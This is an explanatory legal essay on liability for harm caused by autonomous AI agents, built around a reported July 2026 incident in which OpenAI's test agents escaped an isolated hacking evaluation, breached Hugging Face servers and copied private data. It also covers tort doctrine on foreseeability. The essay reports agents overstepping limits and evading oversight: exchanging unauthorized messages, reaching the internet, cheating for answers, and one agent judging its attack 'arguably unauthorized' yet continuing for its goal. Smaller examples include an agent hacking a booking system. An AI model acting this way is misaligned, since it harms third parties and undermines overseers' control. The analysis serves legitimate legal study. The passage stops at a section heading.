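# Liability for harm caused by autonomous AI agents, graded by severity and foresight

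## What liability is and why AI agents strain it

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. People and companies can owe it for their own conduct, for their employees' conduct and for the things they make and sell, and courts have long-settled rules for each. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps and acts on the world with little human supervision. None of these rules fits it well, because it acts without being a legal person, and the company that built it may have had no idea what it was about to do. One proposal is to grade liability by how severe the harm could be and how far anyone, possibly including the agent itself, could foresee it. An incident in July 2026 made the question practical.

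### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. To find the limits of what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on the hard tasks began exchanging unauthorized messages, got onto the internet and searched other companies' computers for answers. Over several days they ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, obtained limited private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. An internal research model did most of this. Most of the agents already had the answers from cheating, but they kept going because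 they had misjudged how OpenAI would score them. The intrusion did not improve their results.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible and called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident". It later added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services.

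Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said after the breach that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). But in August a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law" and asked it to preserve the evidence. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued on September 29 (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own suit on November 16. OpenAI responded that he had singled out one company for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Two members of Congress also cited the breach when they announced a bill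 on emergency shutdown of AI systems (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*).

### The parties

Almost every dispute over an AI agent involves four kinds of party. The developer builds the model. The deployer puts it to work in a product or business. The user gives the agent a task. A third party is someone the agent harms who neither used it nor agreed to its use.

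In the July incident, OpenAI filled three of these roles, since it built the models, ran them and set them the task. Hugging Face was the third party. LASST relies on this overlap in its complaint, which calls OpenAI "both the developer and deployer", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Most cases will be more complicated. In an Australian example from Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, a man told his AI agent to find him a place in a fitness class that was already full. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed someone who had a place. Here the user, the deployer and the developer may be three different parties, and the person who lost a place had no control over any of them.

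Third parties matter so much because they have no contract with the company behind the agent. A business that buys an AI product can negotiate over who pays if it goes wrong, but a stranger harmed by it has to rely on tort law, which covers civil wrongs even between people who have never met.

### The legal tools

Stan (2026) writes in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law would be fairly clear for a human who did what OpenAI's agents did, but that nobody can yet say who is liable when an agent does it. The second claim is a little too pessimistic, because courts have several legal tools they could use to hold the company behind an agent liable. However, each tends to fail at a different point.

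The usual starting point is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff (the party who sues) has to prove five elements: duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and injury. The Hugging Face incident shows what each would involve, although neither of the two suits above is an ordinary negligence claim.

Duty means that the defendant owed the plaintiff reasonable care. A driver owes it to everyone else on the road. It is less obvious whether a laboratory running an internal test owes it to every company with a server on the internet, though the duty is harder to deny if the laboratory tells its models to hack.

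Breach means that the defendant fell short of that care. Judges and juries ask what a careful party in the same position would have done, and they often look to industry practice. AI companies have few settled practices, which Axios gives as one reason negligence is hard to prove against them. OpenAI, however, has published a good deal of evidence against itself. It already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same test could drop more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI can reasonably answer that the test was meant to measure what the models could do without the usual restraints, so some of the restraints had to be removed. But that doesn't justify leaving the monitors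 off, because monitoring a test does not change what a model can do in it.

Factual cause depends on whether the harm would have happened anyway. OpenAI has also supplied an estimate relevant to this question. It estimates that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A defense lawyer would point out that the alert might not have led the team to stop the test, and that OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from its own investigation. Even with those objections, the estimate would give a plaintiff more help than most defendants provide.

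Proximate cause is the requirement that the harm be closely enough connected to the careless act. Courts commonly ask whether the harm was foreseeable, that is, whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it. Lawyers disagree about how specific that anticipation has to be. California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). When another person freely and deliberately causes the harm, courts sometimes hold that this breaks the causal chain between the original carelessness and the injury. If someone leaves the keys in a car and a thief later runs over a pedestrian on purpose, the owner may well escape liability. It is an open question whether an AI agent's choice can break the chain in the same way, but California has ruled out one version of that argument. Since January 1, 2026, a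 defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot raise the defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (Civil Code, quoted in Bot Mutiny). The plaintiff must still prove their case.

Injury may be the hardest element of negligence for many victims of AI agents to establish. Hugging Face lost staff time, had to rebuild machines and had private data exposed, but nobody was physically hurt. American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss because they fear that one careless act could lead to endless claims. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), California's Supreme Court denied such damages to businesses that lost customers after a gas leak drove residents from the neighborhood. Much of the harm done by agents that work through computers will be of this kind, such as lost income, wasted hours and canceled bookings, so a victim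 could show clear carelessness and still recover little.

Courts can infer fault from the circumstances, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios, so a claim doesn't necessarily fail for lack of proof of what happened inside the model. If a self-driving car runs a red light, for example, something has gone wrong even if no one can say where in the software.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution, and the plaintiff has to show only that the activity caused the injury. Courts have traditionally limited strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. Whether it should also apply to AI agents is one of the main disputes in the field. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts will extend it to them under current law, at least if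 judges see AI as socially useful. He still expects negligence law to push companies toward better testing.

Under product liability, those who make or sell a defective product are liable for the harm the defect causes. The defect may be a manufacturing error in a particular item, a flaw in the design of the whole line or a missing warning. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases whose plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and caused psychological harm (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In the European Union, a new directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim for harm from defective commercial software. It is not clear that any of this would help Hugging Face. Bystanders can sue over a defective product, but the law covers products that someone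 has put on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Product liability may therefore not cover a company's most capable and least tested systems.

Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong. In the standard case, an employer is liable for what an employee does on the job, however carefully the employer hired and supervised. AI agents resemble employees in that they work on someone's instructions and for someone's benefit, and the law already uses the word "agent" for a person who acts on another's behalf. LASST states in its complaint that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," which is open to either meaning of the word. But vicarious liability requires that someone else committed a wrong, and something that is not a legal person cannot commit one. A court would first have to impute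 the AI agent's conduct to the company, which means treating it as the company's own. LASST seems aware of this gap. According to Lotz, it alleges both that the agents "knowingly" broke in and that employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

LASST and California have avoided most of these difficulties. Both suits mainly seek to change what OpenAI does next, and Hugging Face is not a plaintiff in either. LASST relies on California's computer-crime and unfair-competition statutes and wants an injunction, a court order to stop certain practices. OpenAI calls that suit "completely without merit". California argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance and wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

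### What liability is for

That choice of remedy reflects one of three aims that lawyers usually give for liability. The most obvious is compensation, so that the person who was hurt does not have to pay for the harm. Another is deterrence, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Tyler Whitmer, the founder of LASST, told Lotz that he hopes an injunction will push the whole industry to change how it develops models. The third is fairness, meaning that whoever chooses to run a risk and profits from it should not leave strangers to bear the cost. LASST also appeals to fairness when it accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making".

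These aims can conflict. New Zealand pays people injured in accidents from a public scheme without asking who was at fault, which compensates well but deters poorly. A fine paid to the government deters harm but compensates nobody. If a court makes a careful company pay for a harm that no precaution would have prevented, the victim is better off, but the company may feel, with some justification, that it is being punished for nothing. Much of the disagreement about liability for AI agents is about which aim should come first.

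### Blame and the responsibility gap

The company in that last example is confusing liability with blame, as people often do. Someone can be liable without having done anything wrong, while a person who drives home drunk and hits nothing is to blame but owes nobody compensation. A company can also buy insurance against liability, but it is still to blame for what it did wrong when the insurer pays.

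Philosophers writing about AI have mostly been interested in blame, and many of them start from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which argued that learning machines leave nobody to hold responsible. Matthias reasoned that it is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer has that control because it fixes the behavior in advance, or the operator has it because the manual explains what to expect. A learning machine keeps changing after it leaves the factory, in response to surroundings its maker never sees, and what it has learned may be stored as numbers that nobody can read as rules. Matthias concluded that even diligent people cannot, in principle, predict its behavior, so nobody has enough control to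 be fairly held responsible. He meant this to apply to legal liability as well as to morality. In his view, society could either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that the traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

The usual reply is that the people who design and deploy the machine remain answerable because, even if they do not choose the particular act, they choose what to build, how to train it, what to connect it to and whether to monitor it. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), added that such a gap would result from human decisions, not from the technology's complexity. People can decide who answers for a machine before they deploy it.

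The Hugging Face incident mostly supports the reply. Nobody at OpenAI picked the target or planned the route, but people there decided to run the test without the monitors, and they restarted it after an outage in early July that the agents had caused. Outsiders can judge those decisions as they would any other human decisions.

Matthias's argument is stronger in the case of the fitness class. The user asked for something innocent, and the developer was far removed from the event and may have taken sensible precautions. Quite possibly, everyone behaved reasonably and a stranger still lost a place in the class. Strict liability could settle who pays, because it does not require control, and that may be enough for the stranger. But it would not settle who is to blame. Matthias thought it unjust to hold people responsible for machines they could not sufficiently control, and making them pay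 regardless does not answer that objection.

### The two scales

If a company can be liable without being to blame, something else has to determine how much it owes and under what standard. The two candidates here are severity and foresight, and each term has two meanings.

Severity is the size of a harm, including how many people it affects, how badly it affects them, how much money it costs, and whether anyone can undo it. Potential severity is how bad the harm could be, judged before the act, and actual severity is how bad it turned out to be. Courts consider potential severity when they decide whether a defendant was careful enough, and actual severity when they set damages. Expected harm is a separate measure, calculated by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 million loss and a certain loss of $10,000 both have an expected harm of $10,000,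 but the potential severity of the first is a thousand times greater. A company with $1 million in the bank could pay for the $10,000 loss but not the $10 million one.

Foresight can mean human foreseeability or the agent's own foresight. Human foreseeability is the legal test already described. It depends on what a reasonable person in the company's position would have anticipated, so a company can fail it without ever having thought of the danger. The agent's foresight is the AI agent's capacity to predict the consequences of what it is about to do, which researchers can try to measure. A developer has to think ahead months before the harm, about every task the agent might ever receive, while the agent only has to predict the results of its next step, with the target in front of it. Writers who propose to make liability depend on whether a harm was "foreseeable" do not always say which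 kind of foresight they mean.

In July 2026 the people and the agents differed in what they foresaw. One team at OpenAI had noticed as early as late May that an agent was posting messages and reaching the internet against the rules, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp what this meant. Some of the agents wrote down the problem as they went. One noted that the group was attacking another company, that this was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", and then gave its goal as a reason to continue. Others called the activity unethical and refused to take part. How far such notes amount to real prediction is debatable, and a Hugging Face employee who worked on the technical review had a milder impression, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

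Severity also depends on whether we count actual or potential harm. The actual harm was limited, but the agents had gained administrator-level control over parts of a platform from which developers worldwide download models, and tampering there could have spread to people who had never heard of the test. This was a moderate case of poor supervision if judged by the damage done and by what OpenAI's managers understood in early July, but it belongs near the top of the scales for both severity and foresight if judged by the damage the agents could have done and by what some of them had written before they acted.

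## What developers and users could have foreseen

In early July, OpenAI's managers did not understand what their agents were doing. That alone would not defeat a negligence claim, because a reasonable person in their position might have noticed more. In the United States, a judge considers foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, and a jury normally considers it when deciding breach and proximate cause.

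Early English courts made wrongdoers pay for the direct consequences of their actions, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them. Owen (2009) recounts that by 1850 an English judge, Baron Pollock, thought nobody should be liable for consequences "which no reasonable man would expect to follow from his conduct". People cannot take precautions against a danger they cannot anticipate, so it seems unfair to call them careless.

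### Duty and the Palsgraf case

American courts have disagreed since a 1928 case about whether the foreseeability requirement belongs under duty or proximate cause. Helen Palsgraf was waiting on a Long Island Railroad platform when a guard, helping a man onto a moving train, knocked a package out of his arms. The fireworks inside exploded, and some heavy scales further down the platform fell on her. She won before a jury, but New York's highest court threw out the verdict. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railroad owed her no duty, because nothing about the package suggested a danger to someone standing so far away. The guard may have been careless toward the man with the package, but negligence, in Cardozo's words as quoted by Kaye, is "a term of relation". Judge William Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes a duty of care to everyone else and that a jury should decide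 under proximate cause whether a harm was too remote.

If foreseeability is part of duty, a judge can decide that question and end the case before a jury hears it. In *New Private Law Theory and Tort Law*, Hylton reads Cardozo's opinion mainly as an attempt to move such decisions from juries to judges and so make the results more predictable.

Cardi (2011), in *The Hidden Legacy of Palsgraf*, reviewed the case law of every American jurisdiction and found that courts in nearly all of them considered foreseeability when deciding duty, often as the most important factor. But they disagreed about what had to be foreseeable. Roughly equal numbers looked for a foreseeable harm, a foreseeable harm to the particular plaintiff, a foreseeable risk, or simply foreseeability in general. Most examined the details of the plaintiff's own case. Some asked whether the injury belonged to a class of risk that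 the defendant had created, which often led them back to those details. Only a handful considered just general categories and left the details to the analysis of proximate cause.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) sorts the states into three groups. Courts in Oregon effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska also presume a duty of care, but a defendant can defeat that presumption with strong policy reasons. These courts follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law. Its drafters wanted to remove foreseeability from the duty stage because judges were using it to decide questions of fact that belong to juries. New York's courts decide case by case, considering the relationship between the parties, the type of harm and the circumstances. If an AI agent caused the same harm in Oregon and New York, the victim might therefore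 reach a jury in only one of the two states.

### Breach and proximate cause

At the breach stage, the jury considers how likely harm was, how bad it could have been and what precautions were available. The exact injury need not have been predictable. Abungu repeats Cardi's example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They are equally careless because each exposes other people to the same range of dangers. The jury is also supposed to consider only what the defendant knew, or should have known, at the time.

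Proximate cause depends more on what actually happened. A common test, in the words of a Connecticut court, is whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A claim can fail because the type of injury, the chain of events or the identity of the victim was too unexpected. Still, courts have treated injuries as foreseeable after some very strange chains of events. In one old railroad case, a collision sent an engine around a circular track until it injured a passenger in a second crash. In another case, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which killed a bystander while workers were removing the taxi.

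The phrase "general nature" leaves courts a lot of room, as two British cases from the 1960s illustrate. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. Two boys were exploring it when a lamp fell in and exploded, severely burning one of them. The House of Lords treated this as an accident involving burns, which anyone could expect from such lamps, and the boy won. In *Doughty v Turner*, a cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal accepted that someone might have foreseen a splash, but it treated the accident as an eruption, which nobody expected, and the worker lost. His accident could also have been described as one involving burns from something hot, but the court chose a narrower description.

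### The stove

The same choice will decide many cases about AI agents. Abungu imagines an agent that runs the thermostat, kitchen appliances and electric stove in someone's home. One night, while the resident sleeps, the agent turns on the stove. Something flammable nearby catches fire, and the resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation.

The resident's lawyer would say it is plainly foreseeable that an agent in charge of household appliances may injure someone. The developer's lawyer would say nobody could have predicted the exact sequence, in which this model, in this house, misread a signal at three in the morning and switched on a burner next to a dish towel. Both descriptions are accurate, and the one the court adopts largely determines whether it finds the harm foreseeable.

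A description between these two is that an agent able to switch on a source of heat may do so when nobody is awake to notice. This is the most useful of the three because the developer could have acted on it by requiring someone to confirm before the stove came on. A developer who knows only that the agent "may injure someone" can do nothing except keep the product off the market, and no developer could have acted on the exact sequence, because nobody knew it in advance.

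A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor then at Northeastern University, and his colleagues later identified four foreseeable points at which autonomous systems fail, according to Northeastern University's *Who is at fault when systems powered by AI put humans in danger?* One is a developer's failure to tell buyers about the many ways a machine's sensors can misidentify real objects. This category is specific enough for a company to act on but still covers accidents that nobody has yet imagined.

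### The argument from opacity

Many legal scholars have nonetheless concluded that modern AI defeats the foreseeability test. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) makes the best-known version of the argument. An AI system may find a pattern hidden in enormous amounts of data, act faster than any human could, or rely on relationships among variables that nobody can picture. Bathaee reasoned that if the system's developers cannot foresee what it will do, a reasonable person certainly can't.

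Bathaee imagined a trading system that is told only to make a profit and has access to market data, news feeds and a Twitter account. It learns to repost news articles before and after its trades, and its designer cannot tell why. Then a stock it often trades crashes within seconds, the system makes money, and investors sue. The designer never told it to manipulate prices and is surprised that it used the account at all. Bathaee offered this example mainly to show how hard it would be to prove intent, but a defendant could use the same facts to argue that the losses were unforeseeable.

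Others have extended the argument to breach. According to Abungu, Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland reasoned that if nobody can forecast how a system will fail, nobody can know which tests or safeguards would have been enough, so a diligent developer may look no different from a careless one. Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, considered harms that also involve human error. In one of his examples, hospital software wrongly recommends surgery, and an anesthesiologist then gives the wrong dose and kills the patient. Foreseeability is easier to establish in this case because American courts have long treated bad medical care as a foreseeable result of negligently putting someone in need of it. There is no obvious reason for that rule to change because software made the first mistake.

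Bathaee worried that developers would be able to harm strangers without compensating them, so he did not mean to excuse developers. But he concludes too quickly that if a system's decisions can't be predicted, the harm can't be foreseen either. Leaving a gate open so that a dog gets loose is careless, even though nobody can predict which child it will bite, or when. Similarly, the designer of the trading system could not have predicted the reposts, but could easily have foreseen that a system told only to make money, and given a public account, might move prices illegally.

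### Abungu's reply

Abungu goes further and argues that developers should not benefit from opacity at all. He borrows the idea of an "abstraction choice" from Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar. Engineers often define a component only by its inputs, its outputs and how the two are related. Every such definition leaves something out, and engineers decide what to leave out. For example, a coffee machine takes water and beans and produces coffee, and where the beans come from is not part of the engineer's problem.

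In Abungu's view, AI developers made this kind of choice when they adopted transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. They could have used decision trees or written rules, which a person can follow step by step, but they chose a design with billions of interacting numbers because it performs better, and gave up the ability to explain what it does. Autonomy comes from a similar trade-off. In reinforcement learning, developers specify what the model will be rewarded for and let it learn how to obtain that reward, so they cannot predict how it will handle every situation.

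Abungu therefore argues that a developer should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that it accepted for the sake of performance. Courts have sometimes reasoned this way. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would have seen what happened.

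Abungu considers several objections to this argument. One is that opacity may be inherent in learning systems, which develop abilities that nobody planned. He answers that developers could still choose more carefully, and that failing to do so when they know the risks is itself a choice. Another is that developers spend heavily on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, but he regards this as a late fix that remains secondary to performance. A third is that building models this way may be reasonable if the whole industry does it. Abungu replies, correctly, that courts have often found common practices careless.

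Abungu's answer about inherent opacity is his weakest. Nobody knows how to build a capable general-purpose agent out of decision trees, so developers can only choose whether to build such agents at all. But that choice may be enough for his argument. A company that releases a product it knows it cannot fully predict has foreseen the important thing, which is that the product will sometimes do what nobody expected. The argument is stronger as an account of who should bear that risk than as proof that any particular harm was foreseeable. Abungu accepts that many of the usual reasons for strict liability also apply here, so a judge who agreed with him might question why the victim should have to prove negligence.

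### What Abungu would change

Abungu's proposed reform is more modest than his argument for it. He would change nothing in states like Oregon. In states like Iowa and Nebraska, courts would let policy reasons defeat the presumption of duty only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security. The largest change would be in states like New York, where a judge would treat a personal injury as foreseeable if it resulted from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of the developer's agent. (An agent is misaligned if it pursues something people did not want it to pursue.) The victim would not have to trace the injury to any particular design choice.

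Abungu gives the example of a hospital agent that schedules operations and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer argues that the error came from an interaction between its planning software and the hospital's data that no reasonable company could have anticipated. In a state that takes a case-by-case approach, that argument could be enough to win summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Kentucky's courts moved to a more categorical approach in 2013, largely because judges had been granting summary judgment to defendants too readily. Under Abungu's rule, the patient's family would get past the duty stage. A jury could then hear how the developer had tested and monitored the agent, and might still find for the developer.

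Abungu's proposal applies only to negligence claims against developers over personal injury, and only to agents that carry out many steps on their own or work with effectively no human oversight. He leaves out purely financial loss because the law has long given people's bodies more protection than their money. His rule would therefore help the person asleep near the stove, but not Hugging Face or the man who lost his place in the fitness class.

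Abungu also uses that narrow scope to answer the predictable complaints that the change would unsettle negligence law and discourage useful inventions. He adds that judges rewrote much of accident law during the industrial revolution, and that a careful developer could still win at the later stages. The tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating have raised a more serious objection to dropping foreseeability from duty. They argue that requiring people to prevent injuries they cannot foresee is unreasonable, and also pointless because it cannot make anyone more careful. Abungu replies that foreseeability would only move to the later stages, that victims have an interest in compensation whether or not anyone becomes more careful, and that developers might respond by building more transparent systems. His point about the later stages is a good one, but the victims' interest in compensation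 is a reason to make companies pay without fault, and an odd reason to let a claim of carelessness go forward.

A bigger difficulty is that Abungu's reform would not change proximate cause, which is where Bathaee saw the problem. Abungu would leave it alone because he thinks juries already treat both sides fairly there. Yet a developer that loses on duty can argue again, this time to the jury, that nobody could have expected the sequence of events, and a judge can still take the question from the jury if no reasonable jury could decide it the other way. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, would take a broad view of foreseeability at proximate cause itself. Abungu's rule would protect victims against early dismissal. That matters a good deal, because a case that survives gives them a chance to obtain the company's internal records, which may contain the best evidence of what it knew.

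### Whether agents are really different

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that the law needs much adjusting. He blames the worry about foreseeability on "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI must be unlike anything courts have dealt with. Negligence requires only that a category of harm be foreseeable. Everyone knows that AI systems make errors, and the likely results are also known: a driving system may crash, and a diagnostic system may miss a tumor. He compares relying on AI to other kinds of risk-taking, such as medical treatment, where a doctor does not have to save every patient but is liable for taking an unreasonable risk with one.

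For Herbosch, the useful questions are therefore about conduct. A developer should test how well its agent does its intended task, warn customers about its likely mistakes and keep accurate logs. The testing should reflect the context, because a single accuracy score may hide the failures that matter most. For example, flagging a healthy scan as suspicious wastes doctors' time, while missing a tumor can lead to a patient's death.

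His confidence depends on the assumption that AI systems are limited to specific tasks, which makes their harms easy to list. He concedes that more autonomous systems might make even the category of harm unpredictable. The assumption of narrow systems quickly became outdated, and many agents can now do almost anything that a person can do with a computer. Yet the July incident did not produce a new category of harm. Unauthorized access to someone else's computers is one of the first dangers anybody would name in a test of hacking ability. People seem to have been surprised by how the agents gained access and whom they targeted.

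Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, are much more pessimistic. They argue that tort law can cope with AI as long as either the user can reliably control the system or the developer can reliably foresee its uses. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a contract controls the result and answers for its mistakes. The developer of a narrow diagnostic tool knows its purpose and can anticipate how it might fail. Agents with what they call "fluid agency" undermine both control and foresight, because their behavior is partly random, changes as they interact with users and adapts to new settings. In their example, an agent built to draft legal contracts ends up making financial forecasts. They would replace the search for fault with strict liability for developers in dangerous fields, softened for those that test and monitor properly, and with no-fault compensation funds for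 widespread smaller harms.

Mukherjee and Chang are right that a fixed "intended use" means little for a system that people can ask to do anything. But a developer that sells such a system can foresee that people will ask it to do anything, or at least that some will take financial advice from a contract-drafting agent. Mukherjee and Chang also emphasize how hard it is to separate the human's contribution from the machine's. This is a serious problem in copyright, where one party has to be the author, but it is less serious in negligence, because a court can hold two parties liable for the same injury without working out which part each of them caused.

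### Whether everything becomes foreseeable

If it is enough that an agent might hurt someone, almost no injury is unforeseeable at the duty stage under Abungu's rule. It is hard to think of an injury caused by an agent's mistake that does not result from misuse, malfunction or misalignment. The word "foreseeable" therefore no longer limits the duty, and it might be more honest to say that developers owe everyone a duty not to injure them carelessly.

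Developers could owe a duty of care to everyone their agents might harm without being liable for every injury. Drivers already owe such a duty to everyone on the road, and it does not make them liable for every accident. Liability also depends on whether the developer was careless and whether the harm came from a risk that called for caution. Suppose an agent books a taxi for someone, and a drunk driver hits the taxi and injures the passenger. The booking was one cause of the injury, but the developer was not careless, and the risk of a road crash would not make a reasonable person hesitate to let software book taxis.

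The danger is that a jury might also use the broad description of the harm when deciding breach, and reason that the developer must have been careless to release an agent it knew could hurt someone. To prevent this, courts should require the plaintiff to prove breach by identifying a specific danger that the developer could have done something about, such as a stove coming on at night, and the precaution it failed to take. If there was no reasonable precaution, the claim should fail, even though the harm was foreseeable in general terms. Some victims would then recover nothing, and Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk.

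### Published accidents and tests

Developers now have plenty of warning about the general dangers. In the Arizona crash, Uber's software did not recognize a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk, so no company can now call such a failure unimaginable. An Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honor it. Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop, and *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) describes the result as "truly wild and unpredictable behavior". Researchers have found that language models playing text-based adventure games tend to seek power. After the accounts that OpenAI and Hugging Face published in 2026, a laboratory that runs a hacking test without monitoring it will find it very hard to claim surprise.

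The dates matter, however, because a court may not use later knowledge to judge earlier conduct. OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying that every major lab has identified the same problem. That response has some force as a complaint about being singled out, but it weakens the company's position on foreseeability, since a reasonable lab would presumably anticipate a problem that every major lab has identified. If the labs identified it only after July, the response is weak evidence of what was foreseeable in July, though it will be strong evidence in the next case. The rule-breaking that one of OpenAI's own teams noticed in late May is better evidence about July.

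A published accident is also weaker evidence about other developers' models. Rane points out that each model learns different things from its training, and that the only way to find out what a particular model has learned is to test it. From a report about one company's agent, other developers can learn about a type of failure, but not how often their own agents will fail that way. Likelihood matters at the breach stage, so a developer that lists fifty conceivable dangers in a safety report is not admitting that it should have guarded equally against all of them.

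### What users can foresee

Rane argues that developers have learned to expect unexpected behavior from AI, but consumers have not. People are used to judging others by how well they speak, so they trust a system that writes fluently and sounds reasonable more than they should. She concludes that the law should not expect ordinary people to foresee what AI will do.

Defendants regularly argue that the user should have prevented the harm. When victims of a crash involving Autopilot sued Tesla, the company said the driver should have been paying attention and stepped in. The Florida jury held Tesla liable in 2025 but put two-thirds of the responsibility on the driver, so Rane is only partly right that the jury found this argument unconvincing. In an earlier California case, a driver who had been using Autopilot pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash. Mukherjee and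 Chang cite that case as an example of a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for how blame falls on the nearest human, even one who had little control.

Businesses that deploy agents fall in between. Herbosch would ask whether they chose an agent suited to the job and supervised it sensibly, and he would expect more of those that better understand its limits. A hospital can reasonably check an agent's conclusions against its doctors' judgment. The man who wanted a place in the full fitness class had no comparable way to check what his agent was doing. He might have wondered how it could succeed, but most people would have assumed that it would watch for a cancellation. That assumption will become harder to excuse if stories like his become common.

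### The incentive not to look

If developers can foresee harm mainly by testing, the law has to be careful about how it treats test results. A test that reveals a danger creates a record that may later be used against the company in court, while a company that never ran the test can say it didn't know of the danger. Rane calls this the foreseeability paradox, in which the people best placed to predict harmful behavior currently have the least incentive to try.

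Negligence law has a partial answer, because it covers what a defendant should have known as well as what it knew. A developer is careless if it skips a test that a reasonable developer would have run. But the victim must then show what the test would have found, which is difficult if nobody ran it and the company has since replaced the model. A court could borrow from the drowning case and make the developer prove that testing would have revealed nothing. Abungu's broad categories would also help a little, since staying ignorant would no longer help a developer at the duty stage.

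Rane argues from incentives and offers no evidence that companies test less because of lawsuits. The effect may be limited, because developers need to test their models to improve and sell them. A company that finds and fixes a danger also has good evidence that it took care. Test results hurt a company most in court when it had them and did nothing, so the temptation to avoid testing is probably strongest where a danger would be expensive to fix. Lawyers may also have more influence over what engineers write down and publish than over whether they run a test.

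OpenAI disclosed details about its missing monitors and about how early its new system would have raised the alarm, and these details are useful to anyone who wants to sue it. American rules of evidence keep plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, so that companies will not hesitate to make repairs. However, most courts do not extend that protection to the investigation that led to the repair. If plaintiffs used OpenAI's disclosures against it, other companies might decide to fix similar problems and say very little about them.

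Rane would make testing a defense. Courts would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do and that nobody should use it for decisions with a significant possibility of harm. A developer could rebut those presumptions by publishing a full analysis of how its model behaves, along with data and code that others can check, and by letting independent testers try the model on a representative sample of its real uses. The developer would also have to review any new use of a model that had already passed. Mukherjee and Chang would similarly reduce liability for companies that test and monitor their AI.

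This would reward the right behavior, but it would suit some products much better than others. Testers can check most of what an agent might do with a stove, but nobody can draw up a representative sample of uses for a general-purpose agent, because its users are still finding new ones. And if an agent is good at breaking into computers, a full public account of what its model can do might interest attackers most.

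## What the agent itself could foresee

A company may have had no warning of a harm that its agent could easily have predicted. Whether the agent's foresight should matter depends partly on how we already treat people, whose responsibility varies with what they knew and what they should have known. Philosophers and courts mostly agree that someone who foresees a harm and goes ahead anyway is more to blame than someone who doesn't foresee it. They have found it much harder to judge people who fail to foresee a harm.

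### Culpable ignorance

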